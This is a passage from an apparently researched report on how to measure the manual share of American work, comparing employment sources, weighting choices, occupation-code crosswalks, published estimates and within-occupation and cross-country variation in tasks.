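The fourth source is the National Employment Matrix, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds for its ten-year projections. The Bureau's *Handbook of Methods* explains that staff divide each industry's employment among occupations, mainly using OEWS, and distribute self-employed workers separately. For 2025, the Bureau puts total employment at 170.3 million jobs, including 9.8 million self-employed workers and 1.5 million employees in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting.

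The table compares OEWS for May 2025 with the matrix for 2024, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* and *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. Most of the OEWS figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Occupations | OEWS | Matrix | OEWS is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers | 6,500 | 836,100 | 99% |
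| Personal care and service | 3.3 million | 4.5 million | 27% |
| Building cleaning and grounds maintenance | 4.5 million | 5.7 million | 21% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.4 million | 7.6 million | 16% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6.1 million | 6.5 million | 7% |
| Production | 8.6 million | 9.0 million | 5% |
| Transportation and material moving | 13.7 million | 14.2 million | 4% |

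The one-year difference explains little of the gap, because total employment in the matrix grew by only 0.3 million between 2024 and 2025. Most of the gap is probably people such as self-employed builders, cleaners, gardeners and hairdressers.

These gaps affect a ranking by volume much more than the national total. The last five groups in the table make up 25.2% of jobs in OEWS and 25.3% in the matrix. The percentages are close because the matrix also adds self-employed people in office and sales work. The official classification puts farmers under management, so they are not in any of those five groups. A researcher who treats every management occupation as office work would misclassify 836,100 farmers.

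The household surveys also differ from OEWS in how they count managers. Recent CPS figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show 20.7 million managers, compared with 11.1 million in OEWS and 13.6 million in the matrix. Self-employment cannot explain the whole gap, because the matrix includes self-employed people too. Some workers probably call themselves managers when their employers put them in another occupation. OEWS puts supervisors in the same occupation as their staff if they spend at least 20% of their time doing the same work. A shift manager who also cooks could therefore be a cook in OEWS and a manager in the CPS, which would make the same workforce look less manual in the CPS.

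Another OEWS rule has the opposite effect. When someone does the work of two occupations, the employer reports the one that requires more skill, even if the other takes up more of the week. A technician who spends most of the day moving equipment could still count as a technician.

### Jobs, hours or pay

Researchers can weight occupations by jobs, working time or pay, and each answers a different question.

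| Weight | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Jobs | How manual is the average job? |
| Hours or full-time equivalents | How much of all working time is manual? |
| Wages | How much of total pay goes to manual work? |

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of work one full-time employee does in a year. Bouquet and Sheffi calculate it from ACS answers:

FTE = (usual weekly hours × weeks worked) ÷ 2,080

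The 139.5 million employees in their data amount to 128.0 million FTEs. Weighting by hours gives the same manual share as weighting by these FTEs, because each person's FTE is their hours divided by 2,080, which leaves the proportions unchanged. The results would differ only if a researcher counted every full-time worker as one FTE, regardless of their hours.

Weighting by wages changes the result much more. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, manual tasks account for 28.9% of FTEs but only 20.0% of pay, so an hour of manual work costs about 62% as much as an hour of other work. But this calculation gives every task in an occupation the same hourly rate, so a dentist's paperwork is valued at the same rate as drilling. The gap therefore reflects the concentration of manual work in lower-paid occupations, not what employers pay for a particular manual task.

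OEWS also publishes wages, but its annual figures usually assume a 2,080-hour year even for part-time jobs. Multiplying them by the number of jobs overstates total pay in occupations with many part-time workers. The table makes that calculation with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Occupations | Average annual wage | Share of jobs | Share of pay at full-time rates |
|---|---|---|---|
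| Fast food and counter workers | $32,150 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Construction and extraction | $65,360 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Registered nurses | $101,420 | 2.2% | 3.2% |

Weighting by pay more than halves the contribution of fast food workers but hardly changes that of construction workers. The true figure for fast food is probably below 1.2%, because many of these jobs are part-time. Pay is a sensible weight for a company estimating how much employers might spend on a machine that replaces manual work, but a poor one for a study of injuries, where hours of physical work matter more than wages.

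### Matching the codes

Joining the scores to the counts takes up to three steps, depending on the source of the counts.

1. Convert O*NET's codes to the six-digit codes of the SOC, the official list of occupations. O*NET sometimes splits one SOC occupation into several. It has separate profiles for critical care nurses and clinical nurse specialists, for example, while OEWS has a single count for all registered nurses. Researchers usually take a plain average of the profiles, because they have no employment count for each. If one variant is 60% manual and another is 20%, the average is 40%. But if nine in ten workers are in the first, the true figure is 56%.

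2. Match the SOC codes to the employment counts. OEWS combines a few occupations that employers find hard to separate. It has one count of 4.3 million for home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation in the country, although SOC has a code for each. A program that looks only for exact matches would drop all 4.3 million. The researcher can keep them by averaging the two scores.

3. For the CPS or ACS, combine the SOC occupations into Census occupations. Bouquet and Sheffi pool the tasks of all the O*NET occupations in each Census occupation and rescale the weights to add up to one. Each O*NET occupation's weights already add up to about one, so a small occupation counts roughly as much as a large one in the same group.

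Many occupations called "all other" have no ratings because they collect jobs that fit nowhere else. In OEWS, four of them (managers, business operations specialists, computer occupations and engineers) add up to 2.3 million jobs, or 1.5% of the total. Dropping these four removes mostly office work. The usual alternative keeps the workers in the total by guessing each occupation's score from the average of related occupations, weighted by employment.

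The codes also change. The 2018 revision of SOC gave many occupations new numbers, sometimes without changing the work they cover. An official crosswalk can easily match occupations that were only renumbered. Mergers and splits are harder, since the researcher has to decide how to combine old scores or divide old counts.

### When a fifth of jobs disappear

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, compared an index of exposure to robots with an older index of exposure to AI. Each index covers 774 occupations, but some codes in the older one were out of date, and the comparison includes only the 682 occupations that matched exactly. These make up 88% of the occupations but account for 80% of the jobs in OEWS (124.7 million of 155.5 million).

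The losses vary widely between occupational groups:

| Group | Jobs in the matched sample | Jobs in OEWS | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.2 million | 5.3 million | 4% |
| Healthcare support | 2.1 million | 7.9 million | 27% |
| Education and library | 5.8 million | 9.1 million | 64% |
| Transportation and material moving | 9.2 million | 13.7 million | 67% |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 million | 13.7 million | 71% |
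| Construction and extraction | 6.3 million | 6.4 million | 98% |

The 0.2 million computer and mathematical workers probably include no software developers or other computer workers. The 2018 revision renumbered every computer occupation but left the codes for actuaries, mathematicians, operations research analysts and statisticians unchanged. Those four occupations have 166,240 jobs in OEWS, which rounds to 0.2 million. If the group contains only these four, its score in the comparison mainly describes operations research analysts, who hold two-thirds of the jobs.

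Similarly, the number of missing food jobs, 4.0 million, is close to the number of fast food and counter workers, 3.9 million, whose code was new in 2018. Home health and personal care aides could account for most of the loss in healthcare support. These gaps appear only in the comparison between the two indices, because the robot index on its own covers all 774 occupations.

The effect of missing jobs on a manual share depends on how manual they are:

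change in the manual share = u × (M − m) ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the fraction of jobs that are missing, m is their manual share, and M is the manual share of the full economy. Losing office jobs raises the result because m is below M. Suppose the full economy is 30% manual:

| Missing jobs | Assumed manual share of the missing jobs | Measured manual share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| 5.1 million computer and mathematical jobs | 2% | 31% |
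| The same jobs, plus 14.3 million in healthcare support, transport and food | 2% and 70% | 27% |
| A fifth of all jobs, all in offices | 5% | 36% |

Losing only the computer workers would raise the manual share by about one percentage point. But Sartor and colleagues' sample also lost millions of care, food and transport workers, so a manual share calculated from it could easily be too low, even though office jobs are missing too.

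### A sample with about half the country's work

Bouquet and Sheffi's losses are larger. Their final sample has 83.6 million FTEs, 65.3% of the 128.0 million they started with, which already excluded self-employed people and everyone over 64. If all 170 million jobs in the matrix had the same average hours as the employees in their data, they would amount to about 156 million FTEs, and the sample would cover a little over half.

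| Step | Occupations | Share of the starting FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET occupations with task ratings | 879 | Not reported |
| After removing occupations without usable answers from workers | 663 | Not reported |
| After statistical checks | 661 | Not reported |
| After conversion to Census occupations | 290 | 65.3% |
| After conversion to an older classification, for comparison with earlier indices | 218 | 45.7% |

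Without employment figures for the first three rows, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from missing ratings and how much from the crosswalk. The last row also conflicts with Bouquet and Sheffi's statement elsewhere in the paper that their scores in the older classification cover 80.9% of employment. They may have used a different total for that figure.

The sample keeps 65.3% of FTEs but only 60.8% of pay. The missing jobs therefore pay about 21% more per FTE than the ones that remain. Since better-paid work tends to be less manual, the 28.9% manual share is probably too high for the employees they started with. The following table combines it with different assumptions about the missing 34.7%:

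| Manual share of the missing work | Manual share of all 128.0 million FTEs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 28.9%, the same as in the sample | 28.9% |
| 100% | 54% |

The extremes are unrealistic, but even values from 10% to 20% lower the estimate by three to seven points. Bouquet and Sheffi's standard errors of a few tenths of a point do not include this uncertainty, because they measure sampling error within the occupations that remain.

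### From occupations to industries and places

A construction company employs bookkeepers, and local governments employ about 369,000 construction and extraction workers. To find how manual an industry is, a researcher therefore averages the scores of its occupations, weighted by their employment in that industry. A second average turns industry scores into a score for a place:

Mₙ = Σᵢ (eᵢₙ × mᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ eᵢₙ

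Mₚ = Σₙ (hₙₚ × Mₙ) ÷ Σₙ hₙₚ

Here eᵢₙ is the number of people in occupation i who work in industry n, and hₙₚ is industry n's employment in place p. Sartor and colleagues follow these steps for 250 industries and 3,217 counties. They standardise the scores after each step, so their results only rank counties. A researcher who starts with manual shares and does not standardise them would get a manual share for each county.

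The second average assumes that an industry has the same mix of occupations everywhere. Suppose a car maker has a third of its workers at a headquarters where 10% of the work is manual, and the rest at a factory in another county where 70% is manual. The industry average is 50%, and the formula gives that figure to both counties. The national total is still correct, but the estimates no longer show the difference between the two counties.

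The gaps in OEWS can also leave out the main kind of manual work in farm counties. In thinly populated counties, a single industry may provide most of the matched employment, and Sartor and colleagues find their most extreme scores in small rural counties. Their county counts date from 2019. National employment in transportation and warehousing grew by 37% between 2015 and 2025, so older counts could miss much of the manual work in a county with new warehouses.

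Researchers can avoid the assumption about industries by using OEWS's local counts of occupations, which cover every state and about 530 smaller areas. These smaller areas are often still larger than a county. In Midland, Texas, 14.8% of jobs are in construction and extraction, compared with 4.1% nationally.

### Checking a published figure

- Find out whether the count includes farms, private households and self-employed people.
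- Look for the percentage of employment that the study kept, since the percentage of occupations can be misleading. Check which total it is a percentage of.
- Compare employment in each major occupational group with OEWS or the matrix. A group that has lost most of its workers often points to outdated codes.
- Recalculate the result with a low and a high manual share for the missing jobs.
- Check whether the weights are jobs, hours or wages before comparing the figure with another study's.
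- For a local figure, check the year of the employment data and whether it comes from local occupations or national industry averages.

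## How much work is manual and which occupations hold most of it

Recent estimates of the manual share of American work range from 29% to 51%. OEWS counts 155.5 million jobs, so the low estimate is equivalent to about 45 million people doing only manual work, and the high estimate to about 79 million. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the studies count and how they add it up.

### The main estimates

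Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, and that these tasks make up 34% of working hours. Together, these figures imply that physical work takes up about 45% of working hours. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports more exact figures from the same study. Physical work takes up 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of it.

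The table compares this figure with estimates from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, from Bouquet and Sheffi, and from the 2025 results of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Requirements Survey.

| Source | What counts | Unit | Weights | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, broad | Handling things, or sensing and moving around (D1–D4) | Labour time | Jobs × estimated task time | 923 occupations | 51.1% |
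| Anthropic | Physical tasks | Working time | Jobs × task time | About 900 occupations | 46% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, narrow | Handling things (D2–D4) | Labour time | Jobs × estimated task time | 923 occupations | 36.3% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs that need medium strength or more | Workers | Number of workers | Employees outside the federal government | 36.0% |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Manual tasks, including care and personal service | Full-time equivalents | FTEs × task frequency | 290 occupations, with 65.3% of employees' FTEs | 28.9% |

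*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), from the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of paid work hours in the United States. This widely quoted figure covers both machines that automate physical work, which the paper calls "robots", and those that automate non-physical work, which it calls "agents". It does not belong in this table because it is not an estimate of how much work is physical. If 46% of hours were physical and machines could automate all of them, at least 11 of the 57 percentage points would still be non-physical work.

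### Where the 29% comes from

Bouquet and Sheffi set out to measure how people divide their work among the tasks in each occupation. They state a manual share of 28.2%, but only for the 216 occupations they compared with older indices. A reader can calculate the manual share for their main sample from their results on exposure to language models. They divide work into three categories according to whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and report each category's share of all FTEs and how much of that category is manual.

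| Exposure to language models | Share of all FTEs | Manual part of the category | Contribution to the manual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 63.5% | 27.2 points |
| Through a chatbot alone | 15.0% | 2.7% | 0.4 points |
| Through software built on a language model | 42.0% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |

The contributions are the products of the two percentages:

42.9% × 63.5% + 15.0% × 2.7% + 42.0% × 2.9% ≈ 28.9%

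Their appendix lists FTEs by type of task, which allows a check:

| Type of manual task | FTEs | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine | 10.7 million | 12.8% |
| Routine | 9.0 million | 10.7% |
| Interpersonal, such as caregiving and food service | 4.5 million | 5.4% |
| All manual | 24.1 million | 28.9% |

The two methods agree. Bouquet and Sheffi describe the 63.5% as "routine and non-routine manual" without mentioning interpersonal work, but the FTE figures in their appendix add up to 63.5% only if interpersonal manual work is included. Without it, manual work would make up 53.2% of the unexposed category and 23.5% of the whole sample.

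### Why the estimates differ

The definition of manual work has the largest measurable effect in these data. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's two figures differ only because the broad one includes work such as inspection, which takes up 14.8% of labour time. Anthropic's 46% lies between them, so it would fit a definition that included about two-thirds of this work, but the studies could also have labelled or weighted the same tasks differently.

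Whether care and personal service count as manual work also depends on the definition. Excluding them lowers Bouquet and Sheffi's total by 5.4 points. The choice matters even more for particular occupations, because it determines whether a care aide who helps someone wash is doing manual work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 36.0% and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 36.3% measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. The first is the share of workers whose jobs require at least medium strength, and the second is the share of time spent handling things. A job can qualify as medium because of a lift that takes up 2% of the day. If every job in the top three strength levels were like that, the lifting would take only 0.7% of all working time. If all these workers lifted all day, it would take 36%. The strength levels alone can't narrow that range. The 36.0% also leaves out light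 manual work, such as arranging flowers.

Incomplete coverage affects Bouquet and Sheffi's estimate most, because their sample is missing about a third of employees' working time. The missing work is probably less manual than the rest, so including it could lower the estimate to between 22% and 26%. That would widen the gap with Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's narrow figure from 7 percentage points to between 10 and 14.

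Farming makes less difference to the national figure. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga take their employment counts from OEWS, which leaves out most farming. Adding all 2.3 million farmers and agricultural employees from the National Employment Matrix, and assuming all their work is manual, would raise the figure from 36.3% to only about 37.2%.

The effect of the task weights is harder to estimate. Bouquet and Sheffi weight tasks by how often people do them, so a four-hour delivery run counts the same as a two-minute form done equally often. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga follow the ONS method, which gives rare tasks more weight because they tend to last longer. This could raise or lower the national total, depending on whether the long tasks are mostly manual. Recalculating one study's total with the other's weights would show the effect.

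The two studies also produced their labels with different prompts, which presents the same problem. Comparing their labels for the same tasks, with the weights held fixed, would show how much of the gap comes from labelling. Until someone does this, the remaining gap can't be divided between labels and weights.

A reasonable reading of these estimates is that roughly 30% to 35% of work involves handling or operating physical things. The true share could fall outside that range, since neither study measured how long tasks take. A share near half is also defensible, but only if "physical" includes work that requires someone to be there in person but involves little handling.

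### Ranking by intensity

The most physically demanding occupations are mostly small or medium-sized. The table ranks some of them by the share of their jobs at the heavy strength level, using 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Place | Occupation | Jobs at the heavy level | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Butchers and meat cutters | 68.5% | 6.6 |
| 2 | Ticket agents and travel clerks | 60.8% | 4.7 |
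| 3 | Highway maintenance workers | 52.1% | 6.6 |
| 4 | Aircraft mechanics | 49.8% | 10.4 |
| 5 | Tyre repairers and changers | 43.5% | 12.1 |
| 6 | Operators of construction equipment | 41.9% | 12.9 |
| 7 | Correctional officers and jailers | 37.4% | 6.9 |
| 10 | Firefighters | 30.3% | 6.1 |
| 12 | Physical therapist assistants | 28.5% | 6.8 |
| 14 | People who move freight and stock by hand | 25.2% | 5.0 |

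The gap of 16.4 points between butchers and highway maintenance workers is larger than the 15 points that sampling error could plausibly produce, so butchers reliably rank higher. Most of the middle rankings are much less certain. For example, the true figure for tyre repairers could be anywhere from about 24% to 63%.

The ranking also has a flaw that more data would not fix. The five strength levels do not overlap, so a job that requires lifting more than 100 pounds counts as "very heavy" and not as heavy. Firefighters may rank tenth partly because some of their jobs are very heavy. Similarly, construction labourers have a smaller share of medium jobs than stockers and order fillers (70.8% against 74.9%), but a larger share of the labourers' jobs may be heavy. Counting all jobs at the medium level or above would give a fairer ranking.

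Different occupations rank first on other measures. Dentists rank highest for the importance of finger dexterity, while hairdressers and dental hygienists have the maximum rating for time spent using their hands. In Europe, building finishers rank highest on Eurofound's manual index. These rankings help identify the work that is most physical in one particular respect, but none of the top-ranked occupations is among the largest in the country.

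### Ranking by volume

The table shows employment (OEWS, May 2025) multiplied by manual share for nine major occupational groups and for registered nurses. Manual share is the share of working time spent handling or operating physical things. The shares are assumptions, with ranges wide enough to test which ranks stay the same when the shares vary.

| Group | Occupations it includes | Jobs | Assumed manual share | Manual work, in full workers |
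|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation and material moving | Truck drivers, freight movers, stockers | 13.7 million | 60–90% | 8.2–12.3 million |
| Food preparation and serving | Cooks, fast food workers, waiters | 13.7 million | 60–90% | 8.2–12.3 million |
| Production | Assemblers, machine operators, butchers | 8.6 million | 60–90% | 5.2–7.7 million |
| Healthcare support | Home care aides, nursing assistants | 7.9 million | 60–90% | 4.7–7.1 million |
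| Construction and extraction | Labourers, electricians, plumbers | 6.4 million | 60–90% | 3.8–5.8 million |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | Mechanics, general repair workers | 6.1 million | 60–90% | 3.7–5.5 million |
| Building cleaning and grounds maintenance | Janitors, housekeepers, gardeners | 4.5 million | 60–90% | 2.7–4.1 million |
| Personal care and service | Hairdressers, childcare workers | 3.3 million | 60–90% | 2.0–3.0 million |
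| Registered nurses | – | 3.4 million | 30–60% | 1.0–2.0 million |
| Education and library | Teachers, teaching assistants | 9.1 million | 10–20% | 0.9–1.8 million |

For transportation, the low estimate is 13.7 million × 60% = 8.2 million, and the high estimate is 13.7 million × 90% = 12.3 million.

Transportation and food preparation hold the top two places under all these assumptions, because even their low estimates exceed the high estimate for production. Even if all construction work were manual, construction would overtake one of them only if less than half of that group's work were manual. The next four places are much less certain. For example, healthcare support would fall behind construction if 60% of care work and 80% of construction work were manual.

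Counting self-employed people would raise the totals for construction and building cleaning, each of which has about 1.2 million more jobs in the National Employment Matrix than in OEWS.

Some single occupations hold as much manual work as a whole group. Under the same assumptions, the 4.3 million home health and personal care aides would do the work of 2.6 to 3.9 million full-time manual workers, and the 3.9 million fast food and counter workers would do the work of 2.3 to 3.5 million. Aides do at least as much manual work as fast food workers if their manual share is at least 91% of the fast food workers' share. That is far from certain, because aides also spend time keeping people company, watching over them and making notes.

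Where these two occupations rank also depends on whether a study counts interpersonal manual work. Excluding it would remove much of the manual work in two of the four largest groups, but very little in production and construction.

The group totals also provide a check on the national estimates. All ten rows together make up between 26% and 40% of OEWS employment. Bouquet and Sheffi's 28.9% and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 36.3% fall within that range, but Anthropic's 46% is above it. The first eight groups have 64.2 million jobs, or 41% of the total. Even if all their work were physical, reaching 46% would require the equivalent of another 7 million full-time physical workers elsewhere. If 90% of their work were physical, everyone else would have to spend an average of about 15% of their time on physical work. That is plausible, since everyone else includes nurses, shop assistants and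 police officers, but it means that a good part of the 46% must come from jobs that few people would call manual.

### How the measure changes the order

Transportation and food preparation have almost the same number of jobs, so which one holds more manual work depends on the measure. Transportation ranks higher on strength, since most stockers and order fillers in the ORS do medium work, whereas most waiters and restaurant hosts do light work. Food preparation would probably rank higher on dexterity, because chopping and plating food takes finer movements than driving a truck or stacking boxes.

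An occupation with a smaller percentage of jobs at the very heavy strength level, the highest, can have as many of these jobs as one with a larger percentage if it employs enough people. The table shows OEWS job counts multiplied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics percentages for that level.

| Group | Jobs | Share at the very heavy level | Very heavy jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation and material moving | 13.7 million | 0.8% | 110,000 |
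| Construction and extraction | 6.4 million | 1.5% | 96,000 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6.1 million | 0.8% | 49,000 |

Construction has almost twice transportation's share of very heavy jobs but slightly fewer of them. That difference in totals is unreliable, because sampling error alone could put the construction figure anywhere from about 45,000 to 147,000. In protective services, which include police officers, firefighters and security guards, 14.9% of jobs are very heavy. At that share, about 740,000 workers would be enough to match transportation's total, and the United States has far more than that. Protective services therefore have more very heavy jobs than any of the three groups in the table, although many of their workers spend most of a shift watching, driving or writing reports.

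Multiplying the importance of finger dexterity by employment produces something close to a list of the largest occupations, because occupations differ far more in size than in their dexterity ratings. No occupation scores above 4.3, so one rated 3.0 needs only 43% more workers than the highest-rated one to overtake it.

The rating for time spent using the hands needs an adjustment before anyone multiplies it by employment. Its scale starts at 1, which means "never", so even people who never use their hands would add to the total. Lawyers have a rating of 1.18 and hairdressers 5.00. Suppose an economy had 5 million lawyers and 1 million hairdressers:

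| | Lawyers | Hairdressers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating × millions of workers | 1.18 × 5 = 5.9 | 5.00 × 1 = 5.0 |
| Rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| Converted rating × millions of workers | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Lawyers rank first in the unadjusted ratings. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 corrects the order, but the result is still not a true share of time.

### Weighting by pay

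Weighting jobs by pay moves nurses up the ranking and fast food workers down. Multiplying the number of jobs by average full-time pay gives about $345 billion for registered nurses, $418 billion for construction and extraction, and $125 billion for fast food and counter workers. The fast food figure is probably too high because many of these jobs are part-time.

If 90% of fast food work were manual, it would equal about 3.5 million of the 3.9 million fast food jobs. Nursing has 3.4 million jobs, so it would hold less manual work by job count even if all of it were manual. By pay, nursing would hold more once about a third of it was manual, because a third of nurses' $345 billion in total pay is more than 90% of fast food workers' $125 billion. If 80% of construction work were manual, about 97% of nursing would have to be manual to match it.

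Pay makes less difference to the order of Bouquet and Sheffi's three types of manual work. Dividing their total pay for each type by its FTEs gives the following averages, in 1999 dollars:

| Type of work | Pay per FTE |
|---|---|
| Non-routine manual | $27,400 |
| Interpersonal manual | $24,900 |
| Routine manual | $24,800 |
| All non-manual | $42,200 |

The three types of manual work pay similar amounts, so non-routine work is the largest and interpersonal work the smallest whether measured by FTEs or by pay.

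### The trend since 1960

The longest comparable series use the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* ratings. In the 2003 study by Autor and colleagues, non-routine manual work fell from 50 centiles in 1960 to 41.3 in 1998, while routine manual work rose to about 54 in 1980 and then fell to 49.2.

Autor and Price's extension to 2009 suggests that the two kinds of manual work then moved in opposite directions. Non-routine manual work rose slightly after 2000, to 43.1. The figure for routine manual work follows from the separate averages for men and women. An overall average of 43.1 for non-routine work implies a weight of about 40% for women, and applying the same weight to finger dexterity gives:

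40% × 55.6 + 60% × 36.2 ≈ 44

Routine manual work seems to have fallen by about five centiles between 1998 and 2009. Changes to the occupation codes and data could explain part of that fall, but they moved the non-routine figure for 1990 by only 1.2 centiles.

These averages do not show whether total hours of manual work fell. American employment has more than doubled since 1960, so the total could have grown even while manual work's share of all work shrank.

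The series also miss most changes within occupations, such as warehouse workers walking less because conveyors bring goods to them. Old job advertisements could help, because employers described duties in the words of the time. But the advertisements include only the duties employers chose to mention, not how long each one takes, so counting mentions would give another index rather than a manual share.

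The evidence for the years since 2009 is thinner. The ORS is not designed to track trends, and the estimates from Anthropic, Bouquet and Sheffi, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga all describe roughly the present, using different definitions. Comparing them by date would mostly show differences in method. A better test would apply one set of task labels and weights to employment in both 2010 and 2025. That would show how shifts in the mix of occupations had changed the manual share, but measuring changes in the work within each occupation would still require new task data.

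## Where one score per occupation misleads

Researchers usually give each occupation one manual score and apply it to everyone in the occupation. Many also apply American scores to other countries, or one year's scores to other years. Each step can introduce errors, which differ in size and direction.

### Workers in the same occupation

Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, measured how much tasks differ among people in the same occupation. They used the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a survey of American workers. Their main sample had 1,333 employees aged 18 to 64 in 241 occupations. In one question on manual work, employees reported how much of the workday they spend on physical tasks, such as standing, operating machinery or vehicles, or making or fixing things by hand. About 60% said at least half.

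Occupation explains about 62% of the variation in these answers, and the other 38% is between people in the same occupation. That 38% is probably too low, because with only five or six people per occupation, each person's answer has a large effect on the average it is compared with. The standard correction raises this share to about 46%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later asked larger samples the same question in its National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow two generations of Americans over their lives. It analysed answers from 3,606 workers in their fifties and 3,656 in their thirties. In both groups, 53% of the variation in physical tasks was between people in the same detailed occupation, so occupation explained only 47%. Occupation still predicted physical work better than any other task, and it explained only 13% of the variation in higher mathematics.

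Some of this variation is noise, because two people with identical jobs may answer differently. Industrial psychologists tend to treat all of it as noise. Autor and Handel tested this against wages, since random errors in the answers should not predict pay. Among people in the same occupation, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the manual scale earned about 14% less. The gap was about 10% after accounting for education, experience, language, sex and race. An unmeasured trait could still affect both a person's pay and their answers, though Autor and Handel doubt this is the main explanation.

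However, the answers do little to help predict wages overall. Occupation alone explains 61% of the variation in wages, and adding Autor and Handel's three task scales (abstract, routine and manual) raises that to 64%. In the Bureau's data, differences in tasks explain 12% of the wage variation within occupations for the older group and 7% for the younger one. At least part of the variation in tasks is therefore real, but we cannot tell from wages how much.

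These differences affect a count of workers above a cutoff, but they do not bias an aggregate manual share if each occupation's score is a true average. Two workers who spend 20% and 80% of their time on manual tasks do as much manual work as two who each spend 50%. The table uses the Bureau's figures for the older group, and its last column is the product of the other two.

| Occupational group | Share of workers | Part of the group that spends at least half its time on physical tasks | Contribution to the total |
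|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 15.4% | 18.0% | 2.8 points |
| Professionals | 23.8% | 27.2% | 6.5 points |
| Technical and sales | 10.7% | 56.1% | 6.0 points |
| Clerical | 14.9% | 32.8% | 4.9 points |
| Construction and repair | 8.4% | 85.5% | 7.2 points |
| Production | 6.7% | 79.7% | 5.3 points |
| Transportation | 6.3% | 87.6% | 5.5 points |
| Service | 13.9% | 72.4% | 10.1 points |
| All | 100% | 48.2% | 48.2 points |

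A researcher who labelled the last four groups manual and the rest non-manual would count 35.2% of workers as manual, 13 points too few. That count would wrongly include 7.2% of all workers and miss 20.1%. Labelling technical and sales workers manual as well would raise the count to 45.9%, close to the correct total, but mainly because the two errors nearly cancel out. Labelling detailed occupations instead of these broad groups would produce fewer errors. Standing also counts as physical work in the survey question, which is probably why many sales workers are classed as manual.

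Occupation scores also miss some differences between groups of people. In Autor and Handel's data, college graduates score 0.87 standard deviations lower on the manual scale than people who finished only high school, and the gap is 0.29 among people in the same occupation. A study that used occupation scores would therefore miss about a third of the difference. It would miss much less of the difference between men and women, because the Bureau found almost no gap in physical tasks between men and women in the same occupation.

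The remedy is to ask workers directly, as the EU survey module did in 2022, and to report the spread of their answers as well as the average. Researchers have also used workers' answers to challenge Frey and Osborne's forecast of how many jobs computers could take over. But the wording of the questions matters as much as who answers them. When Autor and Handel predicted wages from the three task scales, higher scores on their manual scale went with lower pay, even when they averaged the answers by occupation. Higher scores on O*NET's manual scale, which also uses occupation averages, went with slightly higher pay, so averaging cannot explain the difference.

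### The same occupation in another country

Few countries have a database like O*NET, so researchers often use the American one. They convert its codes to the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), assign the American scores to another country's workers, and weight them by that country's employment. Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2020), in *The Global Distribution of Routine and Non-routine Work*, note that studies of technology and globalisation commonly assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. Under that assumption, only a different mix of occupations can make one country's work more manual than another's.

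A single score for farming can mislead because farmers' work differs between countries. An American crop farmer may spend much of the day driving machinery, ordering supplies and keeping records, while a farmer without machinery plants, weeds and harvests by hand. Suppose farming is 60% manual in the United States and 90% manual in a country where half of all workers farm. Using the American figure would understate that country's manual share of employment by 15 percentage points. In a country where 2% of workers farm, the same error would understate the share by only 0.6 points.

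Production work has a similar problem, because O*NET describes the tasks that Americans do and may leave out work that machines do in American factories but people do in poorer countries. If so, a manual share based on its task list would be too low for those countries. Acemoglu and Autor's index of routine manual work can have the opposite error, because it gives higher scores to jobs in which people control machines or keep pace with equipment. An American factory worker's score would probably overstate the routine manual work of someone who uses hand tools in a small workshop.

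Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*, replaced borrowed scores with workers' own answers in 47 countries. They used an OECD survey for 37 countries, a World Bank survey of urban residents for nine, and a survey of six large cities for China. To make the results comparable with O*NET, they chose the combinations of questions whose averages by occupation best matched Acemoglu and Autor's indices in the United States, and applied the same definitions in every country.

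Their main measure is routine task intensity:

RTI = ln(routine cognitive) − ln[(analytical + interpersonal) ÷ 2]

The terms in brackets are scores for non-routine cognitive work, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher RTI means routine work is more prominent in a job. Lewandowski and colleagues ranked occupations by this measure and by the O*NET version, which includes manual tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries but only 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest.

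O*NET scores describe American jobs and can be wrong for the same occupations elsewhere. With these scores, clerical, sales and service workers in Bolivia, Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico seem to do less routine work than managers and professionals there. Many of these workers are street sellers or have similar service jobs, which get highly interpersonal scores because the American versions are highly interpersonal. The workers' own answers indicate that their jobs are quite routine.

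The problem comes mainly from assuming that American jobs are typical, not from differences between the two sets of questions. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this by applying the average answers of American workers in each occupation to every country. The results were much closer to the O*NET scores than to the country-specific ones.

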